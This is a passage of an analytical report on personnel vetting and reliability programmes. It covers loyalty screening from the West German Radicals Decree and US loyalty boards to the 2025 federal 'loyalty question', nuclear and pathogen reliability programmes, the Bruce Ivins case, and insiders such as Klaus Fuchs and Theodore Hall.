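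On 28 January 1972, West German Chancellor Willy Brandt and the heads of the state governments adopted the Radicals Decree, which was meant to keep left-wing and right-wing extremists out of public employment. German officials have to offer an assurance that they will stand up for the free democratic order at all times. Applicants therefore had to pass a positive test of allegiance, which the current US guidelines expressly avoid.

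Before hiring someone, a public employer routinely asked the Office for the Protection of the Constitution, the domestic intelligence service, whether it held any information against them. This enquiry was called the *Regelanfrage*. *Berufsverbote 2.0*, from the civil liberties group Humanistische Union, describes the grounds for suspicion as attitudes, contacts or activities that the service considered hostile to the constitution. The state employed teachers, postal workers and train drivers, so a refusal could shut somebody out of a whole occupation.

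Estimates of the number of checks range from about one million to 3.5 million because the states' records are incomplete. The German weekly Jungle World puts the number of applicants refused between 1972 and 1991 at about 1,250, which is one refusal for every 800 to 2,800 checks. Employers also dismissed people already in post, probably around 260. Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg were the last states to give up the routine enquiry, in 1991.

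The decree's record contains no count of harms prevented, and it is hard to see how it could. The decree targeted teachers and officials who might undermine democracy from within, but nobody had defined that harm closely enough to count it. It wasn't designed to catch spies, and it didn't affect the East German agent Günter Guillaume, who was working in Brandt's office when Brandt adopted it. Guillaume had made a career in Brandt's party as a reliable moderate, as a sensible agent would when the state is looking for radicals.

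Several German states have recently brought back the enquiry, this time mainly out of concern about the far right. Universität Potsdam's *Information über die Zulässigkeit und das Verfahren der Regelanfrage* explains Brandenburg's rule, in force since September 2024, that employers must query the intelligence service before appointing anyone as a career official. Schleswig-Holstein has planned a similar check, which would also help settle doubts about officials on probation. The draft before the state parliament, the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag, exempts trainee lawyers.

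In June 2026, Hamburg's parliament adopted the widest of these schemes, which covers applicants for public jobs in general (ntv, *Hamburg prüft künftig Verfassungstreue bei Bewerbern*, 2026). The text published by the city government, the Freie und Hansestadt Hamburg, also requires a check when an existing employee receives a permanent contract, renews a temporary one or moves to an area of work that gives particular scope for pursuing anti-constitutional aims. *Regelanfrage beim Verfassungsschutz* (Kutter, 2026) reports that the city checked more than 4,000 people in the first month and got five hits, or about one in 800, including an Islamist and a left-wing extremist. A hit means that the domestic intelligence service has relevant information on file, which doesn't show that the person would have done harm.

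Defenders of the check can fairly point out that a database query costs little and that one violent extremist in the police is a serious matter. Both points support Hamburg's extra check on people moving into powerful posts much more than the check on everybody else. In GEW Hamburg's *Regelanfrage beim Verfassungsschutz beschlossen* (2026), Tanja Chawla, who heads the city's trade union federation, argued that the check creates mistrust and weakens democratic engagement. The statistics don't capture any such effect, because they don't count students who stay away from lawful demonstrations for fear of losing a teaching job. They also don't count extremists who decide not to apply.

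| Programme | People checked | Outcome | Spies found by the screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| US loyalty programme, 1947–52 | 6.6 million | About 500 dismissed | None |
| US loyalty and security programmes, 1947–56 | No single reliable count | About 2,700 dismissed, 12,000 resigned | No reliable count |
| British purge procedure, from 1948 | Staff in sensitive posts | A few dozen dismissed, more transferred | No reliable count |
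| West German Radicals Decree, 1972–91 | 1 to 3.5 million | About 1,250 refused, around 260 dismissed | Not its purpose |
| Hamburg, first month of 2026 scheme | Over 4,000 | Five hits | Not its purpose |

### The spies were real

The Venona decrypts, which the US government began to publish in 1995, showed that the American programme had been pursuing a real enemy. Until then, critics had been able to argue otherwise for decades. US Army codebreakers had begun work in 1943 on telegrams between Soviet intelligence officers in America and Moscow. From the decrypts and related evidence, historians have counted about 350 Americans and US residents with covert ties to Soviet intelligence, most of them during the Second World War. They included officials in the Treasury, the State Department and the wartime intelligence service. About half are still known only by a cover name.

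Many of these people spied out of conviction, and Soviet officers often found them through the Communist Party, so the boards had some basis for using party membership as their main proxy. The party had roughly 75,000 members at its peak in the 1940s. If all 350 had been members, which is a generous assumption, about one member in 200 would have been working for Soviet intelligence, compared with one in 270,000 in the adult population, a more than thousandfold difference.

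Party membership failed as a proxy for spying because so few members were spies. Even if all 350 spies are counted among 75,000 members, 99.5% of members weren't spies. The true share was probably higher, because far more than 75,000 people passed through the party over the years and some of the 350 never joined. Soviet officers also commonly told their best sources to drop open party work, so the members a board could still identify in 1947 were disproportionately people nobody had recruited.

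Investigators did find spies by other methods. In 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with documents, and Elizabeth Bentley, the courier who later named Remington, went to the FBI. Venona led investigators to Fuchs, Maclean and Judith Coplon, a Justice Department analyst whom the FBI arrested in 1949, two years after the loyalty programme began. In each case the investigators started with evidence of an act and looked for the person who had done it, whereas the boards had to guess at the act from a person's associations. The boards couldn't use Venona to improve their guesses because the government kept it secret even from most of its own officials.

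The best remaining argument for the loyalty programme is that it deterred spies, but its effect is hard to separate from other causes. Ideological spies became rare in the US government after the 1940s, and most of the Americans caught in later decades spied for money, as one would expect if the programme had driven out convinced communists and discouraged others from applying. But the defections of Gouzenko and Bentley had led Moscow to suspend much of its American network before Truman signed his order. The Communist Party then lost most of its members over the following decade because of prosecutions at home and disillusion after Khrushchev denounced Stalin and Soviet tanks entered Hungary in 1956. These causes all acted on the same people at about the same time, and Truman's programme covered the whole civil service at once, so there is no unscreened department to compare.

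The deterrence argument has to weigh the spies the programmes kept out against the employees the government lost. If the two US programmes kept out ten spies whom no one would otherwise have stopped, the government would have dismissed roughly 270 people for each spy, or lost almost 1,500 if resignations are counted. Someone thinking of Fuchs might accept even the larger number. But the British practice of moving people away from secrets could have stopped the same ten with much less harm, at least where the danger was that they would copy secret material.

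The record also omits spies who were never detected. Roughly 170 people in the Venona traffic are known only by cover names, and some of them may have passed a loyalty check and worked in government until they retired. A programme that removes few people and finds no spies would record the same totals whether there were no spies to find, it scared them off, or it missed them all.

### What political vetting cost in competence

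The Soviet Union and China tested scientists and officials for class background and political reliability throughout their careers, going much further than any Western government. Soviet personnel forms had questions about parents' social origin, relatives abroad and time spent under German occupation. Nobody has measured how much this testing reduced competence, because it happened alongside terror, war and famine. A few episodes come close to isolating the effect.

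In August 1948, with Stalin's backing, the agronomist Trofim Lysenko had the Soviet agricultural academy condemn genetics as bourgeois science. Institutes dismissed or demoted many geneticists, and thousands of biologists lost their posts or had to change their subject. Soviet genetics recovered only after Lysenko lost power in the mid-1960s, by which time researchers elsewhere had worked out the structure of DNA and most of the genetic code.

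Physics largely escaped. Ideologues planned a similar conference in 1949 to condemn relativity and quantum mechanics, but the authorities cancelled it. According to a well-known story, the head of the bomb project warned that without those theories there would be no bomb. Whether or not the story is true, the leadership needed what physicists could build, so it protected physicists whose politics it distrusted. The project relied on secrecy, closed cities and constant surveillance instead of political trust.

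China repeated the pattern on a larger scale. In the Anti-Rightist Campaign of 1957 and 1958, the Communist Party labelled more than half a million people as rightists, many of them educated professionals who had criticised the party at its own invitation. Universities stopped using the national entrance examination in 1966, and when they resumed admissions they chose students largely on political recommendation and class background until the examination returned in 1977. China's nuclear weapons programme had some protection from the worst of the Cultural Revolution, but not all its scientists were spared.

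These extreme cases illustrate how people learn to hide their doubts when an employer punishes candour. In 1957 the Chinese Communist Party invited criticism and then punished those who offered it, so it lost both the critics and what they could have told it. A company that asks applicants about its mission is not doing what Lysenko did, but an AI company that screens for agreement would run a milder version of the same risk, and its safety work depends on staff who will report problems.

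Political vetting also failed to make the Soviet state secure. Adolf Tolkachev, a radar engineer in a closed Moscow design bureau, passed secrets to the CIA for years, partly because of what Stalin's purges had done to his wife's parents.

### American clearances today

Loyalty now plays almost no part in formal US clearance decisions. About 4.2 million people were eligible for access to classified information in 2019, and the number has stayed near four million for most of the past decade. Agencies refuse or revoke clearances in only a few per cent of cases, although the rate varies widely between them and many doubtful applicants withdraw before a decision.

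The best public record of the reasons for denying security clearances comes from the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which decides contested cases for contractors' staff and publishes its decisions without names. Financial considerations are the most common issue year after year. Personal conduct is second, and usually means a false answer on a form. Foreign influence, drugs, alcohol and crime come next. Allegiance to the United States hardly ever comes up.

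Over the course of seventy years, a system that began by examining beliefs has come to decide cases on unpaid tax and undisclosed drug use. This could mean that disloyal people hardly ever apply, or that the system has no good way to recognise them, since a hidden allegiance, unlike a debt, may leave no record. The published decisions fit both explanations. Contested cases are also unrepresentative, because people appeal when they think they can win.

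The largest recent change is the move to continuous vetting. According to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that runs the reform, agencies began enrolling people in national security posts in fiscal year 2020 and had enrolled all of them by the end of 2022. In 2024 they started to add people in "public trust" posts, which carry responsibility but no access to secrets, and expected to finish around the end of 2025.

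The Defense Department reports that it now receives potentially adverse information three years sooner on average for holders of Top Secret clearances, and seven years sooner for holders of Secret clearances. The council calls these results "staggering". Much of the gain arises because automated checks remove the wait for the next scheduled investigation. Under the old system, a Top Secret holder had a new investigation about every five years and a Secret holder about every ten. If problems arise at random times, those investigations would find them two and a half or five years late on average, plus however long the investigation was overdue. The figures don't show that automated checks find more of the people who pose a threat, or that they have prevented a theft or a leak.

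Even so, this is an improvement on a single check at entry, because most known insiders became disloyal after joining. It is also based almost entirely on conduct, so someone may hold any opinion and pass. The council's new questionnaire limits its mental health questions to the most serious illnesses, and agencies no longer automatically reject people for past marijuana use. Its extremism questions cover participation in violence, and the council defines the concern as willingness to use illegal violence for one's views "regardless of political affiliation".

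Speed has been harder to sustain. By early 2021, the government had cut the backlog of investigations from about 725,000 cases in 2018 to under 200,000, and the time for a Top Secret case had fallen from 411 days to 141. Processing then slowed again, and by summer 2024 the delays were affecting agencies' work. The new computer system also fell years behind schedule. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency uses AI for many small decisions within a check, which then go to a human.

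### The 2025 essay question

Ordinary federal hiring began to take more account of applicants' beliefs as security vetting was taking less. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a hiring plan that would recruit "only highly skilled Americans dedicated to the furtherance of American ideals, values, and interests". The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) issued the plan in May. The plan added four essay questions to advertisements for jobs at grade GS-5 and above, which include most professional and many clerical posts. One question asked how applicants would "help advance the President's Executive Orders and policy priorities in this role" and told them to name one or two orders or priorities that mattered to them.

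OPM soon qualified this. Agencies had to include the questions, as News From The States reported, but applicants could leave them blank. Under OPM's guidance, nobody would score the answers, and only the hiring manager and agency leadership, or someone they chose, would read them. In a further memo, OPM warned managers not to use the essays as an "ideological litmus test", according to Government Executive (2025).

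The question was of little use as a security screen, because a spy can praise an executive order as easily as a supporter can. Applicants were allowed to leave it blank, but those who knew that the agency's leadership might read their application had good reason to write something. The question was also about a particular president's programme. An official can be entirely loyal to the United States and its laws and still think an executive order unwise. That official had to leave the essay blank, admit the disagreement or pretend to agree.

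Three unions, led by the American Federation of Government Employees, sued in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Federal Worker Unions Ask Court to Force Loyalty Question Ruling* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the unions asked an appeals court to make the trial judge rule, complaining that he had "failed to act at all". By September, the question had appeared in more than 70,000 job postings, according to the unions' lawyers.

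On 11 September 2026 Judge George O'Toole in Boston suspended OPM's "loyalty question" nationwide. He found that the unions were likely to show that the government had no legitimate interest in the political beliefs of applicants for civil service vacancies, and that the question was "not narrowly tailored" in any case. FedScoop's *Court blocks OPM 'loyalty question' from use in agency job applications* (2026) reports that he relied on sworn statements from federal workers, one of whom had reasonably read the question as asking for her political views. OPM had argued that the essay was optional and that it had told agencies not to hire on the basis of political belief. Raymond's *US judge blocks Trump administration's 'loyalty' question for job applicants* (2026) notes that the affected posts ranged from crane operator to air traffic control specialist to nuclear materials courier. Couriers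 do need careful vetting, but an applicant's opinions about a president's policies are very weak evidence of whether they would steal nuclear material.

The judge found that he could not stop agencies from considering answers they already had, according to Wagner (2026), in *Judge halts ‘favorite EO’ question on federal job applications*. A week later, OPM told agencies to disregard those answers. It has since introduced a new essay question, as Government Executive reported in *Following court order, OPM replaces “favorite EO” question for jobseekers* (2026). The suspension is provisional and lasts until the court orders otherwise. AFGE, the lead union, listed no appeal in its online case summary as of 25 September 2026.

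AFGE is also leading a challenge to a second change, which may matter more to current employees. A new rule lets OPM declare an employee unsuitable, order their removal, and then hear their appeal, which an independent board used to hear. Four unions sued over the rule in August 2026, and the court set the first case conference for 4 December.

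## Reliability programmes for nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens

A security clearance determines whether someone may have access to secrets. People who handle warheads or live anthrax must also be sober, steady and well, so their employers add a reliability programme, which continually checks the fitness and behaviour of people in the most dangerous jobs. The US armed forces have run the best-known one, the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), since the early 1960s. According to GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), a review by Congress's audit office, the PRP continuously evaluates people's "loyalty, integrity, reliability, and discretion", and in 1990 it covered about 66,500 people. Most of the daily work concerns health, drink, drugs and behaviour rather than loyalty.

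### From posting to removal

Suppose the air force posts a technician to a unit that maintains nuclear warheads, in a job the unit has designated as requiring certification. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) describes the process. A certifying official reads her clearance investigation, personnel file and health records, compares them with the demands of the job, and interviews her. If he certifies her, he and others must observe her behaviour in a "frequent and consistent" way for as long as she holds the post. She takes drug tests, and some people in nuclear command and control also face random polygraphs about contact with foreign intelligence.

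She has to report her own medical treatment and personal troubles, and her colleagues and supervisors have to report what they notice. If something worrying comes up, the official suspends her from nuclear duties, looks into it, and either returns her to work or decertifies her. Losing her clearance decertifies her automatically. An instruction from the Department of Defense (2012) describes removal as neither a punishment nor grounds for one, and adds that someone unfit for nuclear duties may still be suitable for other work.

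The Department of Energy, which builds the warheads, has a parallel scheme called the Human Reliability Program (HRP), formed by merging two older programmes (Department of Energy, 2004). It requires more paperwork and more medical checks. *Biological Personnel Reliability*, a set of Department of Energy briefing slides from 2008, lists a top-level "Q" clearance, a new security questionnaire every year, signed medical releases, drug and alcohol tests, and yearly training in recognising changes in a colleague's behaviour. A supervisor can take someone off sensitive work immediately. The regulation treats this as a precaution that does not in itself justify cutting the person's pay, and anyone who loses certification can ask for a hearing.

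| Step | PRP | HRP | What the step mainly judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designation | Unit lists its nuclear posts | Site lists its sensitive posts | The job |
| Background | Existing clearance investigation | Q clearance, yearly questionnaire | Conduct and ties, with a small part for allegiance |
| Records and health | Personnel and medical files | Medical and psychological assessment | Fitness |
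| Interview and certification | One certifying official | Supervisor, doctor and security reviewer, then a certifying official | Fitness, conduct and character |
| Testing | Drugs; polygraph for some | Drugs and alcohol; counterintelligence checks | Conduct and ties |
| Reporting by self, peers and supervisors | Throughout | Throughout | Fitness and conduct |
| Suspension, return or removal | Certifying official decides | Manager decides, with a right to a hearing | Whatever raised the concern |

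Officials assess candidates' values mainly at the interview. The PRP's criteria have long included integrity and a positive attitude towards nuclear weapons duty, which allows an official to reject someone over an opinion. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked his instructors how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The air force removed him from the course and later discharged him for lacking the qualities of a leader. Hering said that he would have carried out a lawful order. Commanders understandably wanted crews who would not hesitate, but they lost an officer who had been open about his concerns.

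### What people lost certification for

The radiologist Herbert Abrams, who studied human error in nuclear forces at Stanford, compiled the Pentagon's yearly counts of permanent removals from 1975 to 1990. These are rounded figures for four of those years:

| Year | People in the PRP | Removed | Share removed | Removed for drug abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,600 | 5,100 | 4.3% | 2,000 |
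| 1980 | 114,000 | 5,300 | 4.7% | 1,700 |
| 1985 | 101,600 | 3,300 | 3.2% | 900 |
| 1988 | 82,700 | 2,300 | 2.8% | 260 |

The other causes were alcohol, negligence, criminal convictions, physical or mental conditions, and contempt for the law. The political scientist Scott Sagan put the usual rate at 2.5% to 5% a year and used it to argue that newer nuclear states, such as India and Pakistan, needed their own programmes. The services seldom publish such totals now, so the best public series is more than thirty years old.

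Figures for a single service look similar. A press article from the time, *Navy eyes evaluations for nuclear clearances*, reported that 436 PRP-approved people in the navy lost their clearances in 1988, 109 of them for drug abuse. Another 81 lost theirs for convictions or for behaviour suggesting "a contemptuous attitude toward law or other duly constituted authority". Contempt for the law is the closest any of these categories comes to a value, and even there officials needed a pattern of acts. The article followed a series of violent incidents at the Bangor submarine base in Washington state, which had left people worried that some of the navy's most carefully screened sailors were unstable.

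Truman's loyalty boards dismissed about one person in 13,000 over nearly six years, while the PRP removed about one in 23 in 1975 alone. Reliability officials were looking for common problems that leave evidence, such as a failed drug test. They could also act on less evidence, because removal didn't have to end a career.

The fall in drug cases probably reflects a real change. In the Pentagon's anonymous surveys, the share of all service members who had used illegal drugs in the past month fell from about 28% in 1980 to about 5% in 1988, after the services introduced mass urine testing. Drug removals per person in the PRP fell by about four-fifths over the same years. But the surveys also suggest that the programme missed many drug users. Even if PRP staff in 1980 used drugs at only a fifth of the general military rate, more than 6,000 of them would have done so in any given month, while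 the services removed only 1,700 for drug use in the whole year.

### People who kept quiet

In January 2014 the air force disclosed that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to their monthly proficiency tests. Investigators discovered this while looking into drug possession. The air force took 92 of the base's roughly 190 launch officers off duty. Some had cheated, and others had known about it and kept quiet. The pass mark was 90%, but commanders used the scores in deciding promotions, so officers believed they needed 100%.

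The exam cheating at Malmstrom is the closest thing to a natural test of peer reporting in a reliability programme, and peer reporting failed. Many certified officers knew about the cheating and did not report it, despite a standing duty to do so. But cheating on an exam they could probably have passed is far less serious than misusing a missile, and they may have thought it harmless. An officer who saw a colleague tampering with launch equipment might well report it.

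In 2016 investigators uncovered a ring of airmen using LSD and other drugs at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, where their unit guarded nuclear missiles. The air force's routine urine tests didn't cover LSD, and the case began when one airman posted a video of himself smoking marijuana. The air force disciplined fourteen of the airmen.

An independent review ordered by Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel in 2014 concluded that the Personnel Reliability Program had shifted from relying on commanders' judgement of reliability to heavy administrative and medical scrutiny. Staff who can be taken off the job because of a doctor's visit have a reason to avoid going. The services have since loosened the rules. The Department of the Navy (2016) abolished temporary decertification and changed the timetable for suspensions, and the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability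 Program* now tells commanders to ask for help if any part of the instruction makes it harder to take care of their people.

Nobody seems to have measured concealment inside the PRP, but there are good measurements from people in a similar position. In 2008 Christopher Warner and other army psychiatrists studied a brigade returning from Iraq. All the soldiers filled in the army's routine health form, which carried their names, and a subsample also answered the same mental health questions anonymously. Reported rates of depression, post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts were two to four times as high on the anonymous version. If PRP staff behaved the same way, self-reporting would miss between half and three-quarters of such problems. They might conceal more than the soldiers did, because they could lose their certification, or less, because the soldiers had the added motive of getting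 home without delay.

Airline pilots can lose their certificates too. In a survey of 3,765 US pilots that William Hoffman and colleagues published in 2022, 56% said they had avoided medical care for fear of losing their certificate, and 27% said they had withheld or misstated something on a health questionnaire. The sample was not random, and worried pilots may have been more likely to respond, but both percentages are very large.

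Airlines had tried to deal with this problem long before the 2022 survey. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) describes a pilots' union committee that pilots can go to when they are worried about a stressed colleague. Trained volunteers handle the case, keep no written records and never report to management. Managers tolerate this because it saves them money. The arrangement lets pilots get a colleague out of the cockpit without ending a career, although the survey suggests that many pilots still prefer to say nothing about their own health.

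### Bruce Ivins

In September and October 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. The FBI spent years investigating the wrong man, Steven Hatfill, who later received a settlement of about $5.8 million from the government. The FBI then turned to Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines since 1980 at the army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him.

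He had about as much access as anyone. He looked after a flask of highly concentrated spores, labelled RMR-1029, which the FBI's geneticists linked to the letters, and he could work alone in the containment laboratory at night. Records show that he spent unusually long evening hours there shortly before each mailing.

Several people had known parts of his history. He had been obsessed with a college sorority for decades and had broken into its houses. He had stolen a fellow researcher's laboratory notebook and vandalised her home. On an army medical form in the 1980s, he put question marks beside items such as hallucinations and improbable beliefs, and nobody followed up. In 2000 he wrote to a colleague about paranoid thoughts. That summer he told a counsellor that he had thought of poisoning a young woman who used to work with him. The counsellor reported this, but the warning didn't reach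 the officials who controlled his access. He kept his access until late 2007, well after the army had tightened its rules on pathogen workers.

A federal judge gave a panel of psychiatrists and other specialists, led by Gregory Saathoff, access to Ivins's sealed medical records. The panel's March 2011 report concluded that his history would have disqualified him from a clearance if the army had known about it, and that the army could have known, because the records existed and he had signed releases. The panel also thought that he had the disposition, motive and means to carry out the attacks, and that the records added to the circumstantial case.

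The case is better evidence for checking existing records than for the deeper psychological screening it is often cited to support. An ordinary conduct and fitness check covers burglary, theft, a threat to kill someone and an unanswered medical question. He would very likely have passed an interview about his values. He was devoted to the anthrax vaccine, and in 2003 the Pentagon gave him its highest civilian award for his work on it. That commitment may have been part of the danger, since the Justice Department's theory was that he sent the letters partly to create a scare that would save the troubled vaccine programme.

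The government's conclusion that Bruce Ivins posted the 2001 anthrax letters may be wrong. No court tested the evidence, and investigators found no spores in his home or car. More than a hundred other people had access to material from the flask to which the government traced the spores. A National Research Council committee reported in February 2011 that the genetic evidence was consistent with that flask, but that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office criticised the statistics behind the genetic tests. Some of Ivins's colleagues never believed that he could have dried so much powder without anybody noticing. Saathoff's panel, which reviewed his psychiatric records, started from the government's account of the crime, could not interview him because he had died, and judged his records with hindsight. Many scientists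 with psychiatric histories hurt nobody. Ivins's record justified taking away his access whether or not he posted the letters, and that conclusion is much safer than any claim that screening would have stopped the attacks.

### Two refusals in 2009

The accusation against Ivins started a debate about whether every civilian laboratory that handled select agents should have a programme modelled on the PRP. Select agents are pathogens and toxins whose possession the US government regulates. Researchers who worked with them already needed a Security Risk Assessment, in which the FBI checked names and fingerprints against databases for crimes, terrorist links, immigration status and a few other grounds for denying access. *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), a report by the US government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB),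 recommended against a national reliability programme.

The board first listed six traits it wanted in a pathogen worker, including emotional stability, freedom from vulnerability to coercion and a positive attitude towards security measures. It then found few ways to measure them. Psychological tests could detect major mental illness, but detecting malevolent intent appeared, "if not impossible, at least extremely difficult". Credit checks were "essentially meaningless" for a workforce that included both indebted graduate students and tenured professors. Medical examinations were a safety measure with no known bearing on malice. Even when a test produced information, the board knew of no objective way to use it to decide whether someone was reliable.

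The board also thought that rules written for warheads suited pathogens poorly. Bombs can be counted, but most select agents occur in nature and can multiply from a tiny sample, so an inventory proves very little. The same is true of model weights, because someone can copy them. Nuclear weapons work was secret from the start, whereas pathogen research mostly takes place in open universities, whose best young scientists can easily choose another subject. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2008) had already adapted the HRP for its pathogen staff, dropping the polygraph and the Q clearance, but still reported that the scheme was a "culture shock for biologists" and that tighter rules made recruiting harder. The board feared that a burdensome programme would slow vaccine research and isolate the remaining scientists from their colleagues, which might make a betrayal more likely.

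It argued, weakly, that the Security Risk Assessment's failure rate of under 1% was a sign that institutions were already screening people effectively. The National Research Council, which had the full count of 192 rejections in 31,349 applications, pointed out that the low rate could equally mean the check was too lax. Of the 192 people refused, 58 appealed and 22 won. Appeals could then only correct factual errors, so at least one refusal in nine rested on a mistake of fact. That is a high error rate for a database check, though those 22 people could at least prove the mistake.

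The board also lacked the most relevant evidence. It noted that it had not been briefed on the personnel side of the anthrax investigation, and the details of what the army could have known about Ivins came out almost two years later. Those details would probably have strengthened the board's call for managers who know their staff, though they might have made it less confident that institutions were already doing the job.

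The National Research Council committee similarly found no single test that could screen out every potential terrorist, and it cited research in which convicted terrorists were no more likely than other people to be mentally ill. It preferred to train staff to notice warning signs, since people who commit terrorist acts usually show some beforehand. It also wanted appeals to consider the circumstances of an old offence, so that a youthful conviction would not bar someone for life.

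### Behavioural screening at Galveston and NIH

A few laboratories tried more than the law required. The Galveston National Laboratory in Texas runs a unit at biosafety level 4, the highest containment level, for diseases such as Ebola. In April 2009, Lemon's *Managing Personnel Reliability at the Galveston National Laboratory* set out a draft programme for the laboratory's roughly 28 level 4 staff. It included two written tests, one of them the MMPI-2, a long personality questionnaire that clinicians use to detect mental disorders. The laboratory already doubted whether the tests were useful, particularly for staff born abroad, and it had considered and rejected credit checks. Lemon thought that close working relationships in a team would probably do far more than a formal programme to reveal problems early.

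A later account by the laboratory's biosafety officer, Zimmerman, lists a clinical interview every three years about depression, anxiety and substance abuse, and no longer lists the written tests. Bringing in one new level 4 worker cost between $4,000 and $7,000, including $2,000 to $5,000 for training, $270 for the mental health assessment and $35 for the background check. Human resources, the health service and the biosafety officer each passed on only a yes, a no or a deferral, so supervisors never saw the medical details. Staff could also opt out of containment work when ill or under strain, without penalty under Lemon's draft. These features give staff less reason to hide a problem, but Zimmerman still listed "Peer reporting fails" among the programme's risks, along with false reports and retaliation.

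The National Institutes of Health (NIH) began behavioural health screening for its own level 4 workers at about the same time. Casey Skvorc and Deborah Wilson described it in 2011 as a way to build trust and cohesion among staff as well as a check on reliability. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress*, a 2012 paper on high-containment research, reported that medical and behavioural screening of this kind generally took one to two months, and sometimes longer. Today NIH's *Biological Surety Program* also covers researchers and technicians at level 3. Its stated aim is to reduce human error, impaired health and behavioural health problems. Neither laboratory has published evidence that its screening identified anyone who meant harm, but there was no reason to expect that it would with groups this small.

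The government required laboratories to assess staff who work with the most dangerous pathogens, but it did not create a single national programme. In July 2010 President Obama set up the Federal Experts Security Advisory Panel, which issued *Recommendations Concerning the Select Agent Program* (2010). Regulations in 2012 then put the most dangerous agents, including anthrax and Ebola, into a new Tier 1. Anyone who wants access to a Tier 1 agent must now first pass a suitability assessment, as described in policies such as University of Nevada, Reno's *Select Agent Personnel Suitability Assessment Program*. The laboratory must then keep assessing that person and have procedures for self-reporting and peer reporting. The FBI check still applies, and staff now renew it every three years instead of every five. The federal requirements do not cover a scientist's beliefs, and each institution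 designs its own assessment. One may rely on references and an interview, while another, usually a federal laboratory, adds the security clearances, polygraphs and psychological tests that ASPR's *Personnel Reliability*, guidance from the US health department, lists as possible elements.

### How much a clean record proves

There is no publicly known case of a PRP member stealing a US nuclear weapon or setting one off. Supporters can fairly call that a good record, but it proves less than one might think. If nothing happens in N person-years of work, the highest yearly rate r that is still reasonably consistent with the record, at 95% confidence, comes from

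$$e^{-rN} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad r \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

Abrams's series covers about 1.6 million person-years, which puts the upper limit on the rate at about one event per 530,000 person-years. At that rate, a force of 100,000 people could still have a catastrophe about every five years. For a laboratory with 35 level 4 workers, ten years without an event would rule out only rates above roughly one in 120 per worker per year.

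As with the loyalty programmes' totals, the record can't show why nothing happened. Coded locks and the two-person rule protected the same weapons over most of the same years, and no nuclear unit went without the PRP for comparison. The working group that reported to NSABB (2008) said of pathogen programmes that it was "difficult to know what was prevented". Peterson (2011), speaking at a later NSABB meeting, concluded that the effect of extra reliability measures "cannot easily be measured", and took this as a reason to do without them. The missing evidence supports that conclusion only if the measures are a heavy burden and the harm they are meant to prevent is limited. For a nuclear weapon, an employer might reasonably keep a programme it can't prove works, especially when the people it removes can still work elsewhere.

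Operating data are much more useful for problems that occur often. An employer can count how many suspensions began with a drug test, a supervisor, a colleague or the person concerned, and how long each problem had lasted. It can also run an anonymous survey alongside the named form, as Warner and colleagues did, to see how much people are hiding. A survey like that might have exposed the cheating at Malmstrom years earlier, because about half the launch officers had something to report.

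## Case histories of trusted insiders who did harm and of people wrongly excluded

Individual cases can show some of what vetters knew about the people they passed and refused, which programme totals leave out. Seven insiders, from Klaus Fuchs in the 1940s to Jack Teixeira in 2023, passed some form of vetting and then disclosed secrets they had promised to keep. Cases like theirs can show how a screen failed, but not how often screens fail, because people remember them for how they ended.

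### Fuchs and Hall

Fuchs is the best case for value-based vetting. He joined the German Communist Party in 1932, fled to Britain the next year and finished training as a physicist there. In 1934 the German consulate in Bristol told the local police that he was a communist, and MI5 filed the information. In 1941 the physicist Rudolf Peierls wanted him for secret atomic work at Birmingham. Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* quotes Peierls recalling that officials hesitated to clear Fuchs and told Peierls not to explain the project to him. Peierls answered that Fuchs would be useless unless he knew exactly what they were trying to do, and the officials gave way.

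They had some excuse for discounting the warning. It came from Nazi officials, who had every reason to discredit a refugee, and after June 1941 the Soviet Union was an ally. But Fuchs began spying almost at once. The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy* dates his offer to the Russians to 1942, while a Soviet intelligence document puts his recruitment in August 1941. He went on to work on the bomb at Los Alamos and then to head theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre. MI5 looked at him again after the war. Reynolds (2003), in *How atom spy slipped security net*, found that MI5's files showed repeated failures to investigate him properly, despite the report of his party membership.

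A check on Fuchs's conduct would have found very little, and his politics were the only warning anyone had. Even after American codebreakers had pointed to him, MI5's investigation produced no evidence of espionage, according to The National Archives, and his conviction in 1950 rested entirely on his confession.

Theodore Hall's background gave investigators much less to find. He was 18 when he arrived at Los Alamos from Harvard in early 1944, the youngest physicist there. He had moved in left-wing student circles, but so had many clever undergraduates of his generation. That October, on leave in New York, he offered Soviet intelligence what he knew about the bomb. In the 1990s he said he had feared what the United States might do if it alone had atomic weapons. He probably already held his general outlook when the army cleared him, but he could hardly have decided to share the bomb before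 he knew about the project. The FBI identified him from decrypted telegrams and questioned him in 1951. He admitted nothing, and prosecutors never charged him.

Barring everyone with a communist past would have stopped Fuchs but probably not Hall. It would also have kept out Philip Morrison and David Hawkins, former party members who worked at Los Alamos, and very likely J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran it. No good evidence suggests that any of the three spied. A narrower response, such as giving Fuchs only part of the problem, would have wronged fewer people, but Peierls had already said it wouldn't work.

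### Geoffrey Prime, who was a spy before he applied

Prime offered his services to the Soviet Union in Berlin in 1968, as he was finishing his time in the Royal Air Force. His Soviet contacts encouraged him to apply to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which hired him, though entry checks are meant to stop applicants like him.

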